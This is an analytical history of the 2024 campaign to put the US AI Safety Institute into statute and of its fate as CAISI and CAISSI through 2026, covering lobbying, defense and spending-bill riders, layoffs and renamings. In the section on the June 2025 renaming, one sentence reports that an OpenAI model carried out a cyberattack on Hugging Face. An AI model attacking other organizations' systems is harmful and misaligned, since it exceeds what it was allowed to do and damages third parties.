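Mohr also argued that the institute would be the main point of contact for companies developing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and would pass on guidance from the national security agencies. Legislation would also let Congress direct and oversee the institute, which so far answered only to the executive branch. SIIA wanted Congress to spend more on it, too. Mohr complained that NIST was drawing on other resources to run the institute and had far less funding than its British counterpart, so the United States would come to depend on British testing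 of American models. The request for more money suggests that SIIA wanted more than a token institute to cite when opposing state laws.

The letter is good evidence of what one large trade association wanted, and Mohr claimed to speak for "industry" when he described support for a federal body. It is weaker evidence of what any single company wanted. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, may have cared more about whether the institute they were working with would survive than about legislation in California.

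### After the election

SIIA had recommended 19 bills or pairs of bills for a year-end AI package, with the institute's two bills at the top. After 5 November, other supporters stopped asking for the institute alone and, like SIIA, put it on lists of AI bills that Congress could pass before it adjourned.

ARI named its list after the lame-duck session. MacKenzie's *The Lame Duck Dozen* limited the list to bills that had passed committee, had cosponsors from both parties, and were projected to cost less than $50 million. The Senate and House bills on the institute took the first two places, so the dozen contained at most eleven separate proposals. The others included the DEFIANCE Act, on sexually explicit deepfakes, a bill on standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and several bills on AI education and the workforce. ARI defined AI bills broadly enough to include the Energy Permitting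 Reform Act.

The cost limit probably explains the absence of the CREATE AI Act, the bill on the $430-million-a-year National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. In mid-November, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others sent Congress a separate letter supporting that bill, which was far more expensive than the one for the institute. The signers included companies that had backed the institute in October.

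ARI wanted a list that nobody could reasonably oppose. "These should be layups," said Doug Calidas, its head of government affairs. To explain why people should not have to wait until 2025, he cited abusive images on the internet rather than the institute. The images made a better example for the public because they were already hurting people, whereas the institute would still exist in January whether or not Congress acted.

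Encode congratulated Trump and J.D. Vance on their victory and offered six priorities that would help their administration "hit the ground running". It also put deepfakes first, with the DEFIANCE Act, and the bill on the institute second. The third priority was the EPIC Act, which would have created a NIST foundation like the one in the Senate bill, so Encode was in effect asking for part of that bill twice, perhaps as insurance. The last three were the CREATE AI Act, the DNA bill, and a provision in the annual defense bill to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. Encode wrote that more than 60 organizations had endorsed the bill on the institute, but they had endorsed the idea and named two bills, which still differed.

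The letter of 21 November differed in tone from the two earlier letters. Eleven organizations signed it, including only one trade association, SIIA. The Center for AI Policy, Encode Justice and ARI had signed both earlier letters. Five others had signed neither: Global Shield, Government Information Watch, the Media Freedom Foundation, the Open Markets Institute and NETWORK, a Catholic social-justice lobby. No company or university signed the November letter, and neither did ITI.

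Without the companies, the signatories of this letter were blunter about the dangers. They warned of AI-powered fraud, hacking, terrorism and bioweapons, and of "misaligned autonomous AI agents", meaning systems that act on their own toward goals their developers did not intend. The two letters that ARI and ITI organized had contained no such warnings. SIIA signed the blunter letter anyway, three weeks after Mohr had warned the same leaders about onerous regulation.

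The eleven groups also made a broader request. They asked the leaders to finish three sets of bills that committees had already approved: the CREATE AI Act, the two bills on the institute, and two on how federal agencies manage the risks of their own AI systems. They argued that the next Congress would have enough to do with deepfakes, displaced workers and smuggled chips. They never mentioned the AI Safety Institute by name, writing only that its two bills would secure long-term support for "NIST's leadership on the science of responsible AI development".

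### Lobbying

The campaigners also had paid lobbyists, and ARI had hired well-connected ones by mid-2024. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* lists Patrick Hayes, a former chief of staff to Senator Joe Manchin, and Lisa Kountoupes, who had handled White House relations with the House of Representatives. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund registered its own staff to monitor the institute and AI proposals in Congress. Anthropic's in-house lobbyists worked on NIST, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource and AI safety, according to ProPublica.

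OpenAI spent $1.75 million on lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times its 2023 total, according to Fortune (2025). That sum covers all the company's lobbying in Washington that year, and the institute may have been a small part of it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported spending $230,000 on lobbying the House and the Senate in the third quarter. Its two in-house lobbyists were Calidas, a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, and Satya Thallam, a former chief economist of the Senate's homeland security committee. ARI said they lobbied on the responsible governance of AI and the 2025 appropriations bills that cover the Commerce Department. It did not name the Senate or House bill, so the disclosure does not show how much of the money went toward lobbying to authorize the institute. The quarter ended on 30 September, after the House committee's vote but three weeks before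 the October letter.

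## The argument for acting before January, tested against what followed

The signatories of the October letter wanted a statute by the end of 2024, but they did not mention Donald Trump or his promise to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) mentioned both when he explained the campaign to TechCrunch that month. His case for acting before January, put together with what other supporters said, had five premises:

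1. The AI Safety Institute existed because of Biden's order, and Trump had promised to repeal the order. This was MacKenzie's starting point.
2. Repeal would close the institute or cripple it. MacKenzie took this to follow. The Center for AI Policy had the same fear for a different reason: no statute protected the institute, so the next administration could do what it liked with it.
3. A statute would protect the institute from a hostile administration. MacKenzie thought it would keep the institute in existence whoever was President. The October signatories claimed only that it would make NIST's role more certain.
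4. Congress funds bodies more readily once it has authorized them. MacKenzie argued that appropriators take authorization as a sign that a body has broad support and will last.
5. Without a lasting institute, other countries would shape the standards for AI. The October signatories made this argument, and Americans for Responsible Innovation repeated it in the press release for their letter.

The first three premises explain the hurry. If a hostile President was about to take office and could close the institute by signing an order, Congress had to act by 3 January. The claims about money and standards would have supported a bill in 2025 just as well.

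### Trump revokes the order and the institute stays

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) cancelled it along with 77 other executive actions. The document did not mention the institute, and it left intact any authority that departments had by law. In February, Axios reported that the institute was still working on the national security risks of frontier models and that no company had withdrawn from its voluntary commitments.

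Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a second order that could have affected the institute, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He told three of his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might obstruct American "global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed. The Commerce Department had presented the institute in 2023 as a way to carry out Biden's order, so the reviewers could have included it if they decided it was an obstacle.

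The institute's role also rested on Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum, which made the institute the government's "primary" contact with AI developers for voluntary testing. Trump ordered his national security adviser to review all of Biden's security memoranda within 45 days, but the role survived. The Commerce Department's June 2025 *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* still described the body as "industry's primary point of contact" for testing.

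MacKenzie's first premise was therefore wrong. Reporters made the same mistake, which was convenient for a lobbyist because a President's promise to repeal an order gives Congress a deadline. The Center for AI Policy's version of the argument was more accurate but gave Congress less reason to hurry, because a Secretary of Commerce could have closed the institute at any time.

### The layoffs of early 2025

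For a few weeks, the campaigners seemed to have been right anyway. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, left at the start of the year, and Elizabeth Kelly announced in early February that she was leaving the institute. The administration left the institute's staff out of that month's AI summit in Paris, where Vice President J.D. Vance called for less regulation. On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people and that the cuts would leave the institute "gutted".

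The administration was targeting employees on probation, which typically lasts a year at federal agencies. The institute was so new that most of its staff were still on probation. The next day, Meyer (2025) wrote in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that the institute had survived the revocation but now seemed "effectively done for anyway". Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said the savings would be trivial and the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks. ARI's Brad Carson called the cuts "a gift to China".

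On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 people, about a seventh of the number first reported. According to Axios (2025), 42 of them worked in the offices that run the semiconductor programme under the CHIPS and Science Act, and none were technical staff. Axios's sources had said in February that all of the institute's employees had technical expertise, so the institute's staff presumably kept their jobs in this round. The 73 do not include anyone who resigned because they expected to be dismissed next.

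These dismissals were part of a government-wide drive to cut staff, led by Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, so they are poor evidence that revoking Biden's order would cripple the institute. Its new employees would have been in danger even if Trump had left the order alone. The dismissals are better evidence that putting a programme into law does not guarantee its staff's jobs. More than half of the people NIST dismissed worked on the semiconductor programme, which Congress had put into law in 2022 and given billions of dollars, while the institute apparently lost nobody in that round despite having no statute.

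It is harder to say what did protect the institute. Axios's sources reported that three Republican senators, Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Jerry Moran, had pushed back against gutting NIST. At his confirmation hearing, Howard Lutnick, the new Secretary of Commerce, had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI, and said he wanted a light-touch, standards-based approach like the one in cybersecurity. The companies still wanted to work with the institute. Any of them could have changed their minds, which was the campaigners' point, but their support was enough in the spring of 2025.

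### A new name and a partly new mission

Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the announcement he complained that national security had long served as a cover for censorship and regulation, but he did not end the testing of American models.

He kept the center, which stayed inside NIST and would go on making voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models for risks to national security. The Commerce Department named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, much the same dangers that had concerned the institute in 2024. The center would also still develop guidelines and help industry with voluntary standards.

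Other duties reflected the new administration's priorities. The center would assess foreign adversaries' AI systems and look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in them. Abroad, it would guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and work to ensure American dominance of international standards. The word "safety" was dropped from the name, and the list of duties refers to "security" instead. The center would also concentrate on "demonstrable risks", a phrase that could exclude dangers nobody had yet observed, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control. In July 2026, however, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, and Representative Jay Obernolte then cited the "loss of control" as a reason the center's work was urgent.

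Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the name change. Carson praised the center's focus on security vulnerabilities and model evaluation, and said lawmakers now had to give it "sufficient resources and authority". His request for more money suggests he didn't think the mission was dead, though as a lobbyist who had to work with the new Secretary, he had reasons to be polite.

The second renaming had even less to do with the work. In late September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents other than statutory ones, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* reported. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The duties listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super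 Intelligence (CAISSI)* page are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### What a statute would have stopped

Either bill would have kept Lutnick from abolishing the institute on his own, at least while Congress funded it, so MacKenzie was right about that much. Trump's two orders of January 2025 also support MacKenzie's argument. Both exempt authority that departments hold by law, so Trump's advisers could not have used a review to end a duty set by statute.

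The administration interfered with the institute but did not abolish it. A President can interfere in most of the same ways with a body that Congress has authorized.

A President can leave the top post empty or keep changing the person in it. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realizing Burns had worked for the company. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director. Neither of the 2024 bills would have prevented any of this, since neither guaranteed the institute its own director.

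Officials can also ignore a body's work. In 2026 the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government took it offline, but its findings had little influence on the decision, which cabinet members, presidential advisers and business leaders fought over. Transformer concluded that the center had been "sidelined", though it was not under threat. Neither of the 2024 bills would have required other agencies to follow the institute's advice.

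The administration also restricted what the center could tell the public. In May 2026 the center announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and days later its staff were told to take the page down. Axios's *AI executive action stalled by infighting* cited a source who said the staff got no explanation. It also described a dispute within the government over whether the Commerce Department or the national security agencies should handle testing. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. In August, members of Congress began asking why.

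The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) overstated the loss when it reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. NIST announced a CAISSI document on preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation, and its name shows that it dates from this autumn. The loss is still serious, because buyers and outside researchers can use an assessment only if they can read it.

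The same Associated Press article, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, reported that officials had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to an office of the White House. Some critics feared that the White House would soften findings to please the industry, while others thought that closeness to the President might bring the center more prominence and money. Trump has also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has 120 days to make recommendations on matters including cybersecurity, biosecurity and standards, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The center works on the same subjects, so its role may change again in 2027.

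The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) shows how far a President can weaken an agency that has a statute. Congress established CISA by law in 2018, and it is much larger than CAISI, but the statute did not protect its employees' jobs. House Democrats counted nearly 1,000 employees whom the administration had fired, sidelined or pushed out. CISA had also gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director when Trump nominated one in November 2026 (DiMolfetta 2026, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*). The Senate was partly responsible for the vacancy, since Trump's earlier nominee met opposition there and one senator reportedly blocked him over a shipyard contract (MeriTalk, *Trump Nominates Palantir's LoSapio to Lead CISA*).

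Depriving a body of resources takes more cooperation from Congress, which decides how much to appropriate. But a President can request little money for it, and an agency head can leave its vacancies unfilled. Neither of the 2024 bills guarded against these tactics.

A law would have only partly protected even the institute's name. Congress chose the name of the Department of Defense, and the administration has rebranded it the Department of War, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director* notes. The administration could likewise have used a different name on the institute's website, even if its statutory name included "Safety".

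A statute might have helped indirectly. Transformer argues that the stability of a legal mandate could attract more talent. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the House Science Committee in July 2026 that the government struggled to recruit AI testers who could earn much more in industry. Researchers considering a pay cut would reasonably ask whether the job would exist in two years, so Transformer's argument is plausible, but the record doesn't show how many people this uncertainty put off.

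### Whether authorization brings money

The center's budget is consistent with MacKenzie's claim about appropriators, but it is weak evidence for that claim. Congress gave the unauthorized institute $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 through 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The House bill would have authorized no more than that, so an appropriator who followed it exactly would have provided the same sum, even though MacKenzie could attribute the amount to the lack of a statute.

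The wider federal budget gives more reason for doubt. Congress often keeps funding programmes after their authorizations run out, and the Congressional Budget Office counted more than $500 billion of such spending for fiscal year 2024. The comparison is loose, because most of those programmes had been authorized once and the institute never was, but the spending does show that appropriators can fund what they want without a current authorization. A fair test would compare similar small agencies with and without a statute over several years, which MacKenzie did not do.

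In 2026 the appropriators may even have limited an authorization while it was still a bill. When the House Science Committee took up a new bill to authorize CAISI, Obernolte wanted $100 million a year, but the text stayed at $20 million. Transformer's sources blamed a House rule that keeps such bills under a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. FedScoop reported instead that Obernolte offered the larger figure as an amendment and withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the center would need.

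Hostility to the center does not explain its small budget either. Kratsios told Obernolte that it could "certainly benefit from more resources", and Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million. The center's extra money came instead from a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. Transformer puts the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of the loan.

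### Other countries and the standards

The October signatories warned of what would happen if the United States had no lasting institute. The institute lasted, so events have not tested that warning directly, but they do show whether other countries took the lead while the institute was weak.

The United States helped launch an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024 and became its first chair. Three months later, the US government refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration on responsible AI, and Britain did not sign either. Within days, Britain renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would no longer work on bias or AI-fueled disinformation. This was four months before Lutnick dropped "safety" from the US institute's name. The network later dropped the word too and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,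 Evaluation, and Science. Britain, the closest US ally, did not continue the safety agenda that Washington had abandoned, contrary to what the campaigners may have expected of foreign governments.

The United States also stayed involved. NIST has announced the network's list of good practices and open questions on measuring AI systems, as well as joint work between CAISI and the British institute. None of this shows foreign governments using the network to write the rules for American companies.

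Chris Mohr of the Software & Information Industry Association warned that the United States would come to depend on British testing of American models, and this narrower prediction has held up better. By July 2026, according to Transformer, the British institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found problems that the companies did not publish, but the reports suggest that developers were getting more usable results from the British institute than from their own government.

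The British lead comes mostly from money and influence. An American statute that provided neither would not have closed the gap, and the bills proposed in 2024 provided very little of either.

### The organization and its mission

The first two of the campaign's five premises were wrong. The institute did not depend on Biden's order, and revoking the order neither closed nor crippled it. A statute would have protected the institute from abolition, which the administration did not attempt, but not from most of what the administration did. MacKenzie's claim about appropriators remains unproven. The fear about standards has come true only in the form Mohr gave it, which concerned testing.

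The organization has survived, still without a statute. Whether the mission survived depends on which part of it one has in mind.

| | AISI, late 2024 | CAISSI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Elizabeth Kelly, its first director | NIST's director, as acting head |
| Yearly appropriation | $10 million | $10 million, plus a loan |
| Testing agreements with developers | OpenAI and Anthropic | Google, Microsoft and xAI added in May 2026; page since removed |
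| Main dangers tested for | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | The same, plus backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems |
| Published work | Voluntary guidance | Guidance continues; model assessments restricted since June 2026 |
| Work abroad | Joint testing and a network of institutes | Both continue, along with opposing foreign regulation and seeking dominance in standards |

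The technical work has survived best. Paul Christiano, whom Kelly hired to run AI safety, was still in that job in July 2026, and the center had signed up more developers, including Musk's xAI, than the institute had in 2024. The center still tests models for cyber risks, much as the institute did under Biden.

The center has lost more of its independence and its public role. Kelly's idea that buyers such as banks would put pressure on developers works only if the center publishes its assessments and readers believe that the White House has not edited them. A fixed term for the director and a firm duty to publish assessments would have protected this part of the mission better than a guarantee that some institute would exist.

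## The attempts to attach the text to the defense and spending bills

Even a bill that only kept the institute in existence had to pass both chambers in December 2024, and its supporters needed to attach it to a larger one. They tried the NDAA first and then the continuing resolution.

For the institute's supporters, the weeks before these bills were published mattered more than the votes. After publication, members could do little except vote for or against the whole text, so anyone who wanted the institute included had to persuade the few people negotiating in private before then.

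### How an unrelated bill gets into a must-pass bill

*Defense Lawmaking* (Chuzi, 2020) uses interviews with a senator, congressional staff and a lobbyist to explain why the defense bill still becomes law every year although the normal process for other authorization bills has collapsed. Members therefore try to add measures to it that have little to do with defense. In 2022, for example, the House added a rabies vaccine programme for the pets of government employees working abroad. Roll Call's *NDAA a magnet for far-reaching amendments* (2022) warned that measures in the House version could still be dropped, because negotiators from both chambers would settle the final text behind closed doors.

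An unrelated measure attached to a larger bill is called a rider. It usually needs three kinds of agreement:

1. **The two chambers agree on the text.** If the House and the Senate have different bills on the subject, the sponsors or their staff have to merge them or choose one.
2. **The committees with jurisdiction clear it.** These are the committees that would normally handle the subject. In each of them, both the chair and the senior member of the minority party are asked whether they object.
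3. **The leaders accept it.** The Speaker, the Senate majority leader and the two minority leaders decide which riders are worth the trouble they might cause. For the NDAA, the heads of the two Armed Services Committees also have to agree, because they write the final text.

A committee's power to block a rider is mostly a matter of custom. Leaders could overrule a committee that objects, but they rarely want to do so for a small bill, since the fight can delay the defense or spending bill that would carry it. A rider therefore stays out unless everyone agrees to it. Because nobody has to vote against it or give a reason in public, it is hard to establish afterwards who blocked it.

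The institute's text needed clearance from Cantwell and Cruz in the Senate Commerce Committee and from Lucas and Lofgren in the House Science Committee, and then the consent of the congressional leaders, Johnson, Jeffries, Schumer and McConnell. The campaigners knew this and had addressed their July letter to the four committee leaders and their October letter to the four congressional leaders.

Of these eight people, Cantwell had written the Senate bill, Schumer had cosponsored it, and Lucas and Lofgren had cosponsored the House bill. Jeffries had no obvious reason to refuse a measure that senior Democrats in both chambers wanted. The other three, Johnson, McConnell, and Cruz, were Republicans whose consent was in doubt. Cruz opposed much of the Democrats' AI agenda and would become chairman of the Commerce Committee in January.

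Lucas and Cantwell had supported different bills, so the text could also have been the problem. But two committees had approved texts on the same subject, and a few weeks was enough time to merge ten pages if the people in charge wanted to.

### The September package

The first chance to get the institute into the NDAA came well before the election. On 20 September the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee, Democrat Jack Reed and Republican Roger Wicker, filed a managers' package, a set of amendments that the senators in charge of a bill propose together. *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* (2024), an overview by the law and lobbying firm Akin Gump, counted 93 amendments. Both parties, the committees with jurisdiction and the Senate leadership had backed them.

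The firm also reviewed the AI provisions in the package, in the Armed Services Committee's own bill and in the version that the House had passed in June, and listed none on the AI Safety Institute. The House version could not have contained Obernolte's bill, which he introduced only in September. The Senate bill on the institute could have been included in the package, because the Commerce Committee had approved it seven weeks before Reed and Wicker filed the package. Either the bill's sponsors did not ask to include it or somebody whose consent they needed refused.

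Senators can also file amendments individually, and one of them may have filed the institute's text that way. This would have made little difference, because the Senate never voted on its own version of the defense bill. An amendment outside the package could not have been voted on, and its sponsor could not have told the negotiators that it had been cleared.

The institute's subject matter did not disqualify it from inclusion in the Senate text, which had a division on economic development and covered some of the dangers that the institute was working on. One provision would have had the President set up procedures for AI vendors and independent researchers to warn the government about biological, chemical and information-security risks from AI systems. Another would have established an AI Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA).

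The Five AIs Act is an example of a separate AI bill that got into the package. Members of both chambers had introduced the bill, which called for a working group on AI with US allies. By September both chambers' defense bills contained identical revised versions of it, and the language stayed in the final text. But its sponsors had an advantage because the bill gave the task to the Department of Defense and so already belonged to the Armed Services Committees.

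### Schumer and Johnson's AI package

The leaders could still add the institute during the final negotiations, and for a time they seemed interested in some kind of AI legislation. On 21 October, the date on the campaigners' second letter, Bloomberg Law's *Year-End AI Bill Gains Momentum as Challenges in Congress Loom* (2024) reported that congressional leaders were considering an AI package for the lame-duck session. The package would have supported research and development and promoted guidelines for using AI, and the institute fit that description well. Schumer and Johnson were still discussing such a package on election day.

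By mid-November, after the election, Axios was reporting that Republicans had little incentive to bargain because they could wait for control of the Senate, and that Democrats cared most about confirming Biden's judges. Congress had 24 legislative days left. Axios called the defense bill the "only driving force" for action on AI.

A House Republican leadership aide told Axios that the chambers were still negotiating over which AI measures to put in the NDAA. Axios named the bills that the House Science Committee had passed in September as top contenders. These included the House bill on the institute, but Axios gave the CREATE AI Act as its example.

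Another bill from the same two committees, to renew the National Quantum Initiative Act, which supports research on quantum technology, had stalled at the first stage. The leaders of the House Science Committee were "extremely eager" to renew the act, and an industry source believed they had the votes. But the Senate Commerce Committee had not produced a text that industry thought could be reconciled with the House's. The AI institute's supporters were further along, because the same Senate committee had approved their bill in July.

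Obernolte told NOTUS that he was "very optimistic" about the institute, and Lieu said it had "a reasonable shot". But Obernolte did not yet know how the bill would pass. He said that its supporters would "try and find a home for it", which suggests that the defense negotiators had not yet accepted the text. He expected "at least part" of the bill to pass, so he was probably prepared to give up some of it.

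Schumer and Johnson never published a package. When the defense text came out on 7 December, Axios reported that their deal "didn't materialize". Schumer, who blamed Senate Republicans, later said that he and Johnson had agreed to pass AI legislation by the end of the year. Even if they had, the agreement may not have covered the institute. A package of research bills and guidelines could have taken several forms, and the two men never said publicly what theirs would contain.

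### How one leader could refuse a rider

The Antisemitism Awareness Act is a better-documented example of a popular bill that failed in the same negotiations. It would have required the Department of Education to use a particular definition of antisemitism when investigating discrimination. The House passed it 320 to 91 in May 2024. Schumer did not want a separate Senate vote, which might have exposed divisions among Democrats or taken weeks of floor time, so in mid-November he asked to include the bill in the NDAA.

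Johnson refused within hours. He said that the NDAA would be "strictly limited to matters pertaining to national security" and told the Senate to hold its own vote, according to Jewish Insider's *How the Antisemitism Awareness Act fell apart*. A source familiar with the talks said he also refused because some conservatives hated the bill and he needed nearly all House Republicans to re-elect him as Speaker in January.

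Johnson then offered to accept the bill if Schumer accepted sanctions on the International Criminal Court, which the House had also passed. Schumer rejected the House's version, and Senate Republicans would not negotiate a milder one because they expected to get the full version in the new year. When the defense talks ended, Schumer asked to put the bill in the continuing resolution instead, and Johnson refused again.

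Johnson is not known to have refused the institute in this way, and its bill had not provoked a comparable revolt among conservatives. But the Antisemitism Awareness Act had passed one chamber with a large majority, which neither AISI bill did, and one leader's refusal was still enough to block it. The Senate Republicans' calculation over the sanctions also applied to AI, since anyone who wanted different terms for the institute could get them more easily after 3 January.

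Johnson's rule about national security cannot explain why the institute was left out. The institute's supporters could point to its work on cyberattacks and biological weapons and to Biden's October memorandum. The negotiators also made exceptions to the rule in the final text.

### The defense bill of 7 December

The Armed Services leaders published the final NDAA on a Saturday, without language codifying the AI Safety Institute. *Yippee Ki-Yay, NDAA* (2024), from the lobbying firm newsletter Franklin Square Tech Weekly, said the bill "notably did not include" the codification, evidently because the firm thought its readers might have expected it.

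The negotiators did accept several other technology measures. They authorized up to $500 million for the Regional Tech Hubs, a Commerce Department program that helps regions outside the established technology centers build new industries. They also provided over $3 billion to replace Chinese equipment in American telephone and internet networks. According to Free State Foundation's *House Passes NDAA With Small Spectrum Provision, But Pipeline Still Empty* (2024), the money would reimburse small providers for removing Huawei and ZTE equipment, and the government would raise it by auctioning radio spectrum.

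These two measures make it difficult to blame the institute's cost or subject for its exclusion. The House bill would have authorized $10 million, one fiftieth of the sum for the Tech Hubs, and the Tech Hubs are mainly an economic development programme.

The final text also included the NSA's AI Security Center, which is easy to confuse with the AI Safety Institute. The center helps the managers of national security systems adopt AI securely and develops defenses against attacks on AI. It does not examine commercial models for dangers to the public. The NSA had announced its center in September 2023, weeks before the Commerce Department announced the institute, and neither had been created by statute. The Senate's provision gave the NSA 90 days to establish the center, the same deadline that the Senate bill gave NIST.

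The center got its statute because the Senate had put it in the annual intelligence bill, which was already a division of the Senate's defense text by September, so its supporters did not need Cruz or anyone else on the Commerce Committee. This route probably explains its success better than any preference in Congress for "security" over "safety", although the name may have helped.

Most of the other AI provisions dealt with the Department of Defense's own staff, data and weapons. Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* (2024) lists 14 sections and traces each to an earlier version of the bill, ten to the Senate's and four to the House's. The NSA center, which the list omits, was also in the Senate's version. The negotiators therefore seem to have chosen among AI provisions already in the House or Senate version. The institute's supporters would have needed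 them to add a new one.

One of the 14 sections affirmed that a human must remain "in the loop" for critical actions in nuclear weapons decisions. The House had already passed this provision in June when Encode asked for one like it after the election.

Negotiators could also drop provisions that had been in an earlier version. The Senate's September text required Americans to notify the Treasury of certain investments in Chinese technology, including AI. The negotiators replaced this with requests for a plan to monitor such investments and a report on how China evades export controls. They also left out the CREATE AI Act and the renewal of the quantum programme, both of which, like the institute, needed an agreement between the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

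The Commerce Committee did not block everything. It also oversees telecommunications, and the money to replace Chinese equipment got through, so its leaders could clear a rider when they agreed on it. The negotiations over the institute probably failed either with the committee's leaders or with the party leaders, since the two approved bills gave the negotiators enough text to work with.

The House passed the defense bill on 11 December, and the Senate followed the next week.

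### The spending bill of 17 December

The continuing resolution was the last bill that could be used to write the institute into law. Government funding was due to run out on Friday 20 December, and House Republicans published their 1,547-page agreement with the Democrats on the evening of Tuesday 17 December. Elkind (2024), in *Congress unveils bill to avert Friday government shutdown*, reported that the bill would keep agencies at their 2024 funding levels until 14 March and provide more than $100 billion in disaster aid.

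Johnson needed Democratic votes because he had a small majority and some of his own members voted against almost any stopgap. That gave both parties a chance to add riders, few of which had anything to do with keeping the government open. The short titles listed in POPVOX's *Further Continuing Appropriations and Disaster Relief Supplemental Appropriations Act, 2025* (2024) include those of bills on music tourism, composting and the sale of fuel.

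The bill also contained many technology measures. The best known was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which would give platforms 48 hours after being notified to remove sexual images, including deepfakes, published without the subject's consent. Axios also found limits on American investment in Chinese technology, measures to secure the supply of chips, a task force on 6G networks and the renewal of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. The bill's table of contents also lists a title that would put the Commerce Department in charge of promoting blockchains (U.S. Congress, 2024).

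Several of these riders came from the committee that handled the institute. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Multiple Cruz-Led, Bipartisan Bills Included in End-of-Congress Legislation* lists a bill on resilient supply chains by Cantwell and Marsha Blackburn, who had introduced the institute's bill together in April, and one on hotel fees by Amy Klobuchar and Jerry Moran. Cantwell and Cruz had evidently agreed on a good number of bills by mid-December.

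The institute's authorization was not in the spending bill either, so either there was no agreement to include it or the leaders had turned it down. On the evening of the release, Axios wrote that the bill had no "additional bills to regulate AI", although sponsors had fought for them. That phrase may not cover the institute, which had no regulatory power. But Axios did not mention the institute among the technology measures in the bill or, two days later, among those the Republicans had removed. POPVOX's list does not include it either, though this is weak evidence because the list also omits the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

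While the spending bill was in trouble, Chris MacKenzie of ARI, which helped organize the campaign, told Axios that there was "still an opportunity for inclusion" of the technology measures. ARI was pushing for two of them, the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the limits on investment in China. This suggests that the bill did not contain a statute for the institute, since MacKenzie had spent the autumn arguing that the institute needed one before January and would have had every reason to ask Congress to save it.

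### Musk, Trump and the replacement

The agreement lasted about a day. Elon Musk, whom Trump had picked to co-lead the Department of Government Efficiency, posted dozens of attacks on it on X. He called it "one of the worst bills ever written" and said that members who voted for it deserved to lose their seats. On Wednesday 18 December, Trump and Vance demanded a "streamlined" bill and an increase in the debt ceiling. Their demand in effect meant dropping a bill on preventing youth poisoning that Vance had sponsored as a senator, which is on the Commerce Committee's list of riders.

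Johnson withdrew the agreement, and the bill, H.R. 10445, died in committee without a vote, according to LegiScan's *US HB10445* (2024). Cantwell formally reported the Senate bill on the institute the day Johnson withdrew the agreement, but by then the leaders were looking for riders to remove.

On Thursday the Republicans tried a shorter version, which Trump endorsed. They had removed the deepfake bill, the investment limits and the other technology measures, Axios reported. The House voted it down that evening. On Friday the House passed a third version, H.R. 10545, by 366 votes to 34, according to Voteview's *118th Congress > House > Vote 1235* (2024). The bill became law on 21 December.

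The third version provided stopgap funding and disaster aid and extended some expiring programmes, many of them in health and agriculture. Communications Daily's *House Approves Revised CR Proposal, Telecom Bills Not Restored* (2024) confirmed that Congress had not restored the NTIA's renewal or the other technology bills. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, called for an inquiry into Musk's role. She pointed out that one of the lost provisions, which would have had the government screen American investments in China, could have affected him. She had no proof that this was his motive, and he had publicly attacked the bill for its spending.

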